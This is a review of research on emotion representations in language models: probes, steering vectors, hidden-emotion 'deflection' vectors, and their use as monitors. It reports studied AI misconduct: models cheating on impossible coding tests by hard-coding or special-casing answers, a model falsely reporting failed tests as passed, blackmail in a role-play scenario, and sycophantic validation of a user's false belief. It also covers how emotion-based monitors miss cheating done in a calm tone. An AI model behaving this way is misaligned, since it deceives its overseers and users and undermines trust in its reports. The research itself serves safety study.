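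| Gemma, Apertus's stories | 0.01 (layer 4) | 0.75 to 0.13 (layers 16 to 17) | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.01 (layer 40) |

In Apertus, the main axis starts to track pleasantness about 60% of the way through the model. In Gemma, it stops tracking pleasantness after about 40%, and the drop happens within a single layer.

Gemma probably doesn't lose information about pleasantness at that point. The researchers measured how similar the overall arrangement of emotions was between layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no two layers in Gemma scored below 0.73, even on opposite sides of the drop. The main axis is just the one along which the emotions vary most, so a large difference unrelated to pleasantness could become the main axis while pleasantness remained readable along another. Training a classifier to detect pleasantness at each layer would test this more directly.

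The axis for pleasantness also changes direction with depth. When Apertus read its own stories, the cosine between the axes from any two layers stayed within ±0.49. Some of this variation may be noise, especially in early layers, where the axis barely tracked pleasantness. Still, a happiness vector from one layer may work poorly for steering another, even if both layers arrange the emotions in much the same way.

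Van der Ben and colleagues didn't steer either model. Gemma would be a good test of Wang and colleagues' range, which corresponds to roughly layers 20 to 30 in that model. Steering might work best in those layers even though the main axis no longer tracks pleasantness there. If steering worked better around layer 16, the range would look less like a general rule.

### Vectors with the same meaning and different effects

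Two vectors can represent the same emotion but have different effects because later layers use them differently. Readings from Claude's "blissful" vector predict its preferences at layers where steering with that vector has little effect. A direction that fails to steer the model at the layer where it best detects an emotion might therefore succeed a few layers earlier. A single failure to steer is thus poor evidence that recognition and expression use different directions.

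Comparing the two kinds of direction at the same layer would give stronger evidence. Researchers could build one anger vector from users' messages and another from the model's angry replies, then add each at equal strength during generation, testing every layer separately. If only the reply vector made the model sound angry at the same middle layers, depth couldn't explain the difference. If both vectors produced anger in those layers but failed in the last one, they could still share a direction, because the failure would be due to the layer.

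## Emotions that are recognised but not expressed in the reply

A model can recognise that a user is angry and still answer politely, whether it uses the same direction to recognise and express anger or different ones. Even with a single anger direction, activation along it would be high on the angry message and low on the polite reply.

### How often replies echo the user

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* measured both recognition and expression. Its dataset contains about 400,000 short texts, drawn from Reddit comments, neutral comments rewritten to express an emotion, and synthetic posts. A large model, Qwen3-32B, labelled each text as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Probes on the final layer of two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, correctly predicted the label for 79% and 77% of test texts, compared with 14% for random guessing.

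The two smaller models also replied to the texts, either with no system prompt or with the prompt "You are very emotional." or "You always remain calm and composed." Qwen3-32B labelled the emotion of each reply. For each emotion, the table shows the percentage of texts with that emotion that received a reply with the same emotion.

| Model and system prompt | Anger | Disgust | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
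| Qwen, none | 17.8 | 14.4 | 56.4 | 80.8 |
| Qwen, emotional | 9.0 | 7.4 | 94.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen, calm | 5.7 | 3.4 | 51.4 | 73.1 |
| Llama, none | 15.5 | 7.9 | 49.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama, emotional | 19.8 | 6.3 | 82.1 | 55.6 |
| Llama, calm | 14.0 | 6.7 | 50.7 | 60.5 |

Without a system prompt, fewer than one in five angry messages got an angry reply. A system prompt telling the models to be very emotional didn't make them mirror the user. Qwen gave half as many angry replies to angry messages as before. Both models answered most sad messages sadly, but only about 15% of their sad replies went to sad users, so the prompt seems to make the models sound sad whatever the user feels.

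The study also describes the models as expressing anger almost only to angry users, but in its own data, only 62% of Qwen's angry replies and 59% of Llama's were to angry messages.

The labels are also questionable. In the paper's sample exchange, the user writes "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" and the label is sadness. A cheerful reply would therefore be counted as not matching the user's emotion. Errors like this would make replies look less similar in emotion to messages than they are, although using one model to label both could make them look more similar.

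### Traces of the user's emotion during the reply

The user's emotion remains detectable in the model's activations while it writes the reply. The researchers trained a separate probe to predict the emotion of the user's message from activations at random positions in replies of up to 512 tokens. The probe also received each position's distance from the start of the reply. Anger and fear stayed detectable longest, over hundreds of tokens. Joy and surprise faded quickly, and disgust faded much faster than anger.

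This probe may be detecting only the wording of the reply, since a reply that begins "I understand why you're frustrated" reveals the user's emotion. The study itself suggests that anger persists because the assistant keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone.

Researchers could test this by running the replies through the model again without the user's messages. If the probe still worked, the wording of the replies would be enough to explain the result. If it failed, the model would probably be carrying over information from the messages, perhaps along directions like Claude's other-speaker vectors. Either way, the probe was trained on reply tokens, so it may not necessarily use the same direction as one that detects anger in a message.

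### A lower score on the same direction

In *From Encoding to Generation*, researchers built a direction for each of ten emotions from 400 short descriptions of emotional situations, subtracting the average over all ten emotions. They then gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 20 opening messages for each emotion and used the same directions to compare each message with the model's reply at layer 11.

The average cosine with the direction for the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the message to 0.125 in the reply. The cosine fell in 77% of the 200 message-reply pairs. It fell most for "furious" (by 0.269) and "angry" (0.229), less for "sad" (0.085) and "lonely" (0.077), and only slightly for "hopeful" (0.017). For "grateful", it rose by 0.070.

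These changes are evidence of how the model responded, but not of whether it has a second direction for expression. For this comparison, the researchers gave the model the finished message and the finished reply as separate input texts, so neither score was measured while the model was generating text. A calm reply written by a person would presumably score low on the anger direction too. Replies that people judge to be angry but that score low on this direction would be evidence for a second one.

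The researchers also took readings at each token as the model wrote, which is closer to measuring expression. They report that the match with the user's emotion generally decreased towards the end of a reply, but the appendix has a placeholder where the supporting figures should be.

The model probably didn't overlook the emotion, because while writing the reply it gave the emotional tokens in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other tokens. But attention weights don't show how those tokens affected the reply.

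The direction for "grateful", which was learned from text, scores higher in the model's reply than in the user's message. This is only weak evidence for a shared direction, because the message may not express gratitude. In one "grateful" message, the user says only that their car broke down on the way to work. The labels describe the whole situation, and the user may not mention the reason for gratitude until later in the conversation. Almost any warm reply could score higher on gratitude than that message.

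The "grateful" direction scored highest of the ten for 17 of the 20 replies to grateful users. To interpret this, we would need to know how often it also scores highest for replies to frightened or angry users. If it often does, the direction may be measuring politeness.

The set-up also encouraged calm replies. The system prompt told the model that it was a medical assistant and asked it to reply in one or two sentences and rate how emotional the user's situation was. The researchers offer two explanations for the drop. A supportive listener may appropriately answer fear or anger with calm, or training may have made the model generally prefer positive and neutral language, which the medical role could strengthen.

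With only 20 replies per emotion, small differences between emotions could easily be due to chance. For example, "devastated" was never the highest-scoring direction in replies to devastated users, but the true rate could still be about 15%.

### How training changed Claude's emotions before a reply

Sofroniew and colleagues examined the effect of training more directly by comparing Claude before and after its chat training (post-training). For both versions, they measured the cosine similarity between the same story vectors and the activations at the Assistant colon. The table gives averages over all their prompts for nine of the 171 emotions.

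| Emotion | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 |
| Calm | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 |
| Exuberant | 0.009 | −0.019 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 |

Post-training lowered the readings for many expressive emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant, and raised those for subdued and often unhappy ones. The "angry" reading hardly changed, so training doesn't seem to have kept Claude polite on these prompts by lowering anger before the reply.

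Some of the replies changed in a similar way. When a user called Claude basically perfect, the earlier version sounded flattered, while the trained version said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. When another user had stopped talking to most people because they preferred talking to Claude, the earlier version first said it was honoured by the user's trust, while the trained version expressed concern immediately. The researchers chose these examples from prompts where the readings had changed a lot, so a typical reply may have changed less.

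Because the vectors were fixed, a shift could mean that training changed which emotion Claude prepares to express, or that training slightly changed the directions.

The shifts were also very similar for neutral questions and emotionally challenging prompts (r = 0.90), so training seems to have added much the same emotional profile whatever the user wrote. Claude probably doesn't now answer ordinary factual questions gloomily, so part of the shift may be a constant offset at the colon that has little effect on tone. Researchers could subtract the average shift and check whether the remainder predicts how replies to particular users changed.

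Probe readings can also depend on who seems to be asking. *fable and mythos model welfare* reports that emotion probes on Claude Mythos 5, a later model, showed more joy and tranquillity and less sadness and fear when an opening line presented the question as an interview by Anthropic's model welfare team.

### Vectors for an emotion that a speaker hides

A speaker can also have an emotion and not show it. To study this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues that begin by describing what one speaker really feels. The instructions required the speaker's words to give no hint of that emotion. In one dialogue, Cameron has missed a third promotion and is privately desperate, because the money was supposed to cover medical bills, but calmly tells a coworker that the person who got the job will do well.

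The researchers paired each of 15 felt emotions with each of the 14 others as the one shown, giving 210 pairs with 100 dialogues each. To get a vector for felt anger, they averaged the activations over the speaker's turns in all dialogues where the speaker felt angry, then subtracted the average over all felt emotions. As with the story vectors, they also removed the main variation in neutral text.

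The resulting vectors had very low cosine similarity with the story vectors for the same emotions. The design itself contributes slightly to this. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part f for the felt emotion and a part s for the shown one. No speaker in these dialogues both feels and shows anger, so before the cleaning step the vector for felt anger is

(f(anger) − mean f) − (1/14) · (s(anger) − mean s)

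The second term subtracts a little shown anger, which lowers the cosine with the story vector. The effect should be small unless f varies much less than s.

The hidden-emotion vectors partly reflect the emotions that speakers show instead of the ones they hide. For example, the vector for hidden anger is relatively similar to the story vectors for "docile" and "hurt". But when the researchers removed nearly all of the space that the story vectors span, the hidden-emotion vectors kept about 80% of their length, so the story vectors can't account for about 64% of their squared length.

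To find out what the vectors represent, the researchers searched a large collection of text for the passages that activated them most. The vector for hidden anger responded to people saying "I am not angry" or "it's okay" when they might well be angry. The one for hidden desperation responded to a character who brushed off a question by saying it was just family stuff. The researchers therefore call the vectors emotion deflection vectors. Those for positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people have fewer reasons to hide happiness.

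### Steering towards "I'm fine"

In the steering test, a character called David has an obvious reason to be upset, and a friend says she knows how he feels and offers help. Claude then wrote David's answer either without steering, with the deflection vector added, or with the ordinary story vector subtracted.

| David's emotion | No steering | Deflection vector added | Story vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
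| Sad | Feels lost without his grandmother | Says he's fine and needs to be alone | Is glad to see her and "really excited" |
| Desperate | Is confused and doesn't know what to do | Says twice that he isn't desperate, just a little down | Thanks her and says he is a bit overwhelmed |
| Angry | Is so angry that he could kill his wife | Says he is hurt and thought the marriage was good | Says he is very happy but unsure what to do |
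| Afraid | Says Jack is going to kill him over a debt | Says he's a man and isn't afraid of anything | Explains the debt and the threat more calmly |

Subtracting the story vector often weakens the emotion or replaces it with a more positive one. Adding the deflection vector usually makes David deny the emotion or play it down. The anger example fits this pattern least well, because David doesn't deny being angry and openly talks about another painful emotion. The researchers show only one answer for each condition and don't include random directions for comparison.

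When the researchers multiplied the deflection vectors for negative emotions by the model's output weights, the words the vectors promoted most still named the hidden emotion. These vectors make David deny the emotion, and a denial often names the emotion it rejects. "I'm not afraid" contains "afraid", just as a confession of fear would. Researchers therefore can't tell from the promoted words whether a vector makes a speaker express an emotion or deny it.

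These vectors also show that a direction can carry information about an emotion and still fail the read-then-steer test. The fear deflection vector comes from text about frightened people, but adding it makes David claim to be fearless. This direction seems to represent the act of hiding fear rather than fear in general.

### When users insult the model

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether Claude's own replies activate the anger deflection vector. In nine prompts, the user attacks Claude, for example by calling it useless or threatening to have it shut down. Claude typically answered these very calmly. The anger deflection vector was active during its replies, while the story vector for anger was not. In eight other prompts, the user describes an injustice, such as a scammer taking a grandmother's life savings. Claude didn't suppress its negative response to these, and the deflection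 vector stayed inactive.

This pattern fits the idea that the vector becomes active when a situation calls for anger but the speaker doesn't show it. The result for insults also held after the researchers removed the space of the story vectors. After this removal, the vector was inactive on calm and neutral prompts.

The vector was also active on some strongly positive prompts. The researchers can't explain this, and suggest that a confounding factor may remain. One possibility is that the vector responds partly to comments about Claude itself, since the positive prompts all praise Claude and the hostile ones all criticise or threaten it, while the prompts about injustice concern other people. Prompts in which a user insults someone else's work, or makes a neutral remark about Claude, would help to test this.

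Other examples fit the name "deflection" less well. In a therapy role-play, the fear deflection vector became active when Claude found the courage to voice uncensored thoughts, which is closer to overcoming fear than to hiding it. The desperation deflection vector was active on puzzles with several constraints, including one where Claude was adding up letter values to find a word with the right total, though nobody in that text is obviously hiding desperation.

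### Why the researchers call it deflection

Sofroniew and colleagues reject the idea that a vector active while Claude calmly answers an insult is a sign of hidden anger, mainly because the vectors are active on denials and adding them produces more denials. If the sadness deflection vector represented sadness that David really felt, adding it should probably have made him sound sadder, or at least made it harder for him to say that he was fine.

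The researchers also point to the blackmail scenario, in which Claude plays the email assistant Alex. The anger deflection vector became active as Claude drafted its politely worded threat, while the story vector for anger was much less active. But steering with deflection vectors had modest or insignificant effects on how often Claude blackmailed. The researchers argue that if the vector represented internal anger, they would have expected strong enough steering to make blackmail more common.

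This argument is less convincing than the one from steering David, because the ordinary anger vector doesn't steadily increase blackmail either. Blackmail peaked at a steering strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, Claude angrily told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. Strong hidden anger might therefore also leave the blackmail rate low. Desperation is a clearer comparison, because adding the ordinary "desperate" vector did make blackmail much more common.

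### States that the model doesn't report

A model might leave out an emotion for reasons other than deflection. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered models into a pain state and asked them about it while the steering was still on. Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed every time, Llama 93.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 78.1%.

The steering still affected what the models wrote. When an unsteered model judged the pain-steered answers as if they were someone else's text, it found pain in 15% to 79% of trials, depending on the set-up. The 79% figure came from a version of Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter, a small trained add-on. That version named pain in only 2.2% of its own reports. For fear-steered answers, the judge found fear in 62% to 78% of trials.

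The paper attributes the low rate of reporting more to the question, which is about the model's own state, than to text that hides the state. In David's denials, by contrast, the wording itself hides the emotion. A model's answer to "how do you feel?" is therefore a poor measure of whether a steering vector has changed its tone. The tone wasn't always specific to pain, since the judge also found sadness in 19% to 73% of the pain-steered answers in the Qwen set-ups.

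### The search for a lasting emotional state

The story vectors represent the emotion that is relevant at the current point in the text. A person who has just had bad news may still be sad while talking about the weather, but the "sad" story vector may be inactive then. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not that emotion affected the words.

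They generated dialogues of five kinds, each starting with a description of how one speaker feels. They then trained one classifier on all the dialogues combined to choose between 15 emotions from the activations on that speaker's turns. The table shows its accuracy on the held-out 10% of the data, where guessing would give 6.7%.

| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
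| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about characters with another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data, although its results looked good at first, especially for emotions that the speaker never shows. When they ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents, the activations were very low overall, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content.

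The accuracy figures give some reason to doubt that the probe detects a speaker's lasting emotion. If it did, it should be at least as accurate when the speaker shows that emotion, because the words would provide additional evidence. But the probe was more accurate when the speaker was discussing someone else's emotion.

The neutral-topic dialogues are the cleanest test because the researchers added emotional descriptions to existing neutral conversations. For the other four kinds, a model wrote the description and the conversation together, so the speaker's words may contain hints of the emotion. Accuracy on the neutral topics was much lower, but still almost six times chance. The description itself could explain the above-chance accuracy, because it names the emotion and attention can carry that information to later tokens.

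Searching for the passages that activate a probe most is also an imperfect test. When Hollowell applied it to the story vectors in Gemma 2 27B, at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even in documents that contained the vector's emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A probe that peaks on meaningless tokens could therefore still be useful. The very low activations on natural text are a separate problem. A test on conversations that people wrote would be more informative than either the peaks or the low activations.

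Sofroniew and colleagues don't rule out a lasting emotional state. A model might represent one in a way that a linear probe can't detect, or it might store the emotion at earlier tokens and use attention to retrieve it when needed. In the second case, Claude could stay gentle with a grieving user throughout a long conversation without a "gentle" direction being active at every token.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* found long-lasting traces of the user's emotion, but this evidence is inconclusive. Its probe was a small nonlinear network, so it could have found patterns that a linear probe would miss. But the researchers tested it on replies to the same kinds of text as in its training data, and the lasting-state probe also did well until it was tested on a different kind of text.

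## What the match or mismatch means for monitoring, steering and claims about feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest running emotion probes while a model is in use, so that a spike in desperation or anger could trigger extra checks on the output or human review. The monitor would need to detect the Assistant's emotion, but a direction that serves for both recognition and expression also responds to the emotions of anyone else in the text, such as the user.

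In the blackmail scenario, for example, the "desperate" vector activates on the executive's plea for secrecy, before Claude has done anything wrong, so a monitor that checks every token would raise a false alarm.

Restricting the monitor to the Assistant's turns would prevent that false alarm but not others. When Claude writes a story, the readings follow the characters' emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues ran some of the probes on transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards success at tasks. Most of the high readings came from text in the prompt or from emotional writing that the task called for, such as role-play. A high reading can also accompany good behaviour. For example, the "angry" vector is active while Claude considers a request to get young, low-income players to spend more on a game with gambling-like features, and Claude then refuses the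 request.

A reading at the colon after "Assistant" might give an earlier warning. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each 50 times. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings at the colon. Every run of a version has the same text up to that point, and so the same reading, which means the reading can help identify a risky situation but can't predict which runs will end in blackmail.

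A monitor for the user's distress would have to take its reading on the user's tokens or use an other-speaker vector, because the present-speaker vector should give a low reading while the model replies calmly.

### Cheating without visible desperation

The emotion in a model's text can be a poor guide to which vector is affecting its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Claude could admit this or cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The table shows roughly how often it cheated.

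| Vector | Subtracted (strength −0.1) | Added (strength +0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 5% | 70% |
| Calm | 65% | 10% |

In one task, Claude had to add up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function could. Without steering, it cheated 30% of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction or subtracting the "calm" direction at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100%, and the opposite changes lowered it to 0%.

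In an unsteered example, Claude concluded that the test was too strict and kept its honest solution. With the "desperate" vector added, it noticed that the test lists increased in regular steps. It then wrote a function that checked only the first ten numbers before applying a formula, so a list that broke the pattern later would get the wrong total. Its reasoning did not sound desperate. With "calm" subtracted, Claude used much the same trick but wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. These outbursts generally became more common as the steering got stronger.

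A monitor that estimated Claude's mood from its writing would miss the cheating under steering with the "desperate" vector, because the writing sounded calm. A monitor that checked what the code does could still catch it, because Claude openly discussed using a formula. The experiment doesn't show how often desperation leads Claude to cheat while sounding calm when there is no steering.

The result also exposes a weakness in the read-then-steer test. The "desperate" vector more than tripled the rate of cheating on the task, but the tone of the output in this example suggests that it had no effect.

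### Readings before a model cheats

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar reading rises before an unsteered model cheats. They had models write stories in which an everyday task, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly, without using emotion words or stating how the task was going. The difference between the mean activations on the two sets of stories gave a direction for a task going badly.

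They then compared 48 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B cheated on a programming task with contradictory tests and 48 in which it didn't. Over the ten turns before the cheating, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In the other runs, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated the two groups with a detection score of 0.77.

The level of the reading was much less useful. In 73% of the runs without cheating, it reached the level at which other runs cheated, so a monitor with a fixed cut-off would raise many false alarms. A monitor that tracked changes within a run should do better, but even that might not work in every model, because in GPT-OSS-20B the reading was as high in runs that failed without cheating as in runs that cheated.

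### Steering away from distress

People who steer a model assume that a direction can change its behaviour without damaging what it recognises. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that whether this holds depends on the steering strength. On one task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting, at a strength of 0.25, the direction for a task going badly reduced cheating to 39%. Subtracting a desperation vector reduced it to 64%, while subtracting a random vector made no difference. Subtracting a nostalgia vector reduced it to 83%, so a small part of the effect may not be specific to distress.

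Larger pushes nearly eliminated cheating, but Qwen also stopped noticing that the tests contradicted each other.

| Strength subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies to failed tests that mention the contradiction, in runs without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

In 13 of 20 runs at a strength of 0.5, Qwen repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even just after receiving a message that it had failed. Qwen still solved a fair version of the task in all 20 runs at this strength, but those runs can't reveal the problem, because a report that the tests passed is correct when the task has been solved.

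Steering is risky when a model uses the same direction for recognition and behaviour, because subtracting that direction can stop the model from cheating by stopping it from recognising failure. Strong steering against desperation had a similar effect. Some of the damage may be more general, since Qwen's score on school maths problems also fell by 5.8 points at a steering strength of 0.5.

Emotion vectors can change the substance of a reply as well as its tone. The "calm" vector made Claude cheat less, but both it and the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who are wrong. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally suggested coincidence. With "loving" added, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the belief. Subtracting "loving" made Claude blunter than usual.

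A vector that detects the right emotion may not have the intended effect when used for steering. The other-speaker vector for anger made Claude apologise, and Qwen's joy vector worked no better than a random one at the layer where emotion was easiest to read.

### Training a model to sound calmer

Developers could train a model not to show distress, but Sofroniew and colleagues worry that this would leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. In their summary of the work, they describe such masking as a form of learned deception that could spread to other behaviour.

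The worry is justified only if training can stop a model from expressing an emotion it still represents. Claude's deflection vectors make this plausible, because they show a model can represent a speaker who hides an emotion. But a calm reply isn't itself evidence of concealment, since training might instead have reduced whatever led to the distressed replies.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested this on a model that often sounds distressed. They gave models impossible puzzles and ordinary questions, rejected every answer, and had another model score the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. One of Gemma's replies ended with "I give up" and a string of crying emojis. In the eight-turn puzzle conversations, over 70% of Gemma-3-27B's runs scored 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

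The researchers then used direct preference optimisation on 280 pairs of puzzle replies to train Gemma to prefer the calm reply in each pair over the more frustrated one. Across all the evaluations, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. Fine-tuning on calm replies alone didn't work.

Soligo and colleagues tested whether the distress remained inside the model after retraining by measuring how strongly the activations promoted about 1,200 emotion words, compared with ordinary conversations. They ran the original and retrained models on the same frustrated replies, so calmer wording couldn't explain a difference. Scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5 in the retrained one.

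The results of training different layers are also evidence against simple concealment. Training only the last 20 layers wasn't enough, but training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer. If Gemma had just learned to block emotional words at the output, training the last layers should have been enough.

The internal measures fell along with the expressed distress, but they aren't conclusive because they rely on emotion words. Training might make Gemma less likely to use those words without removing other effects of distress, such as a tendency to cheat. However, Claude's deflection vectors for negative emotions promote the names of the hidden emotions. If Gemma had learned to hide distress in the same way, its internal measures would probably have stayed higher.

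Retraining made Gemma express much less distress without lowering its results on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding. Separate directions for recognising and expressing emotion could explain this, but so could a single direction that became less active when Gemma's own answers were rejected.

The retrained model could still become distressed. When Soligo and colleagues had it continue replies that were already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more. That share was lower than the original chat model's but similar to the base model's.

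*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) measures what share of a small add-on's parameters must be trained to bring out a behaviour. In the original Gemma, training 15–25% of them brought out as much distress as training all of them. In Qwen and OLMo, training up to 25% wasn't enough. Researchers could look for a remaining tendency towards distress in the retrained Gemma by repeating this test to see whether distress has become harder to bring out.

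Soligo and colleagues leave open whether their result will hold for more capable models. They suggest that Gemma's breakdowns may be incoherent because it can't manage its output strategically. A stronger model might learn to sound calm while keeping an internal state that still affects what it does.

### One set of vectors for every character

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that Claude's shared vectors are evidence against the idea that it feels emotions such as sadness, although using the same direction to recognise and express sadness might seem to support that idea. Being sad is different from thinking that someone else is sad or playing a sad character. A person's own pleasure or pain also has a quality that Williams calls "mineness". Claude uses the same present-speaker vectors for itself, the user and fictional characters, so the vectors seem to lack this quality.

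This is a good reason not to treat an active vector as a private feeling. It is weaker evidence that Claude has no such feeling, because the model could combine a shared direction for sadness with separate information about who is speaking. That combination might be specific to the Assistant.

Williams also looks for evidence that the vectors motivate Claude as pleasure and displeasure would, by making it seek more of some things and less of others. The blackmail results don't fit a simple scale from good to bad, since adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common. Williams finds little other evidence of this kind in the study, but the preference experiment provides some: adding "blissful" to the description of an activity made Claude choose it more often. Researchers have yet to test whether a model will act to change its own internal state, as a person with a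 headache might take a painkiller.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the shared vectors differ in an important way from human emotion, which people typically experience from a single first-person perspective. But they argue that the vectors matter even if they are part of simulating characters, because Claude does its work by playing one, the Assistant. A representation of the Assistant's desperation can therefore affect the code Claude writes. The cheating results support this argument about behaviour, but they don't show that Claude feels desperate, and the researchers explicitly decline to infer any subjective experience.

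*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the view that emotion vectors are evidence of what models have imitated, not of consciousness. Imitation would explain why the vectors exist and match the right emotions. It could also explain some of their effects on behaviour, since a model trained on human writing would learn that desperate people cut corners. Stronger effects would still be evidence about consciousness only if the right kind of computation is enough to produce it, which is disputed.

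### Objections to calling the vectors emotions

Some critics object even to the term "functional emotions", which Sofroniew and colleagues use for behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by these representations. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that emotions do more than classify situations and shape responses. Fear, for example, also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and these changes last for a while. They think Claude's vectors are better described as representations of emotion concepts.

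They also point out that the same emotion produces varied patterns in human brains, whereas each of Claude's emotions has one consistent vector. But this contrast may come largely from the method, because averaging over 1,200 stories gives one vector per emotion no matter how much the stories differ.

Goldenberg and Gross's objection about attention is stronger, because Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure whether the vectors change what Claude attends to. But Goldenberg and Gross also say that the vectors don't narrow Claude's attention, which hasn't been tested. Steering could affect attention, because later attention blocks read the activations it changes. Researchers could steer with a fear vector and measure whether attention becomes more concentrated on threats, and for how long.

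*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a position between these two. It accepts that language models have a limited but real form of functional emotional organisation. But it defines an emotion as an organised pattern of changes in a model's internal state, so a single vector could not be an emotion.

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust compares the functional use of "emotion" to the use of "memory" for laptops, which nobody takes to mean that a laptop experiences remembering. Rust would still prefer a different word for Claude's states, but finds few good alternatives.

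The word researchers choose for a state can affect which vectors they test. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think their direction for a task going badly is not well described as a single emotion. About 66% of its squared length lies outside the space of 53 emotion vectors, and it promotes words such as "unable" more than words for feelings. But when they rescaled the emotional and non-emotional parts to the same length and subtracted each separately, subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the other part reduced it only to 70%. "Desperate" may therefore be too narrow a name for what makes a model cheat, but a purely non-emotional description would omit the part with the larger effect.
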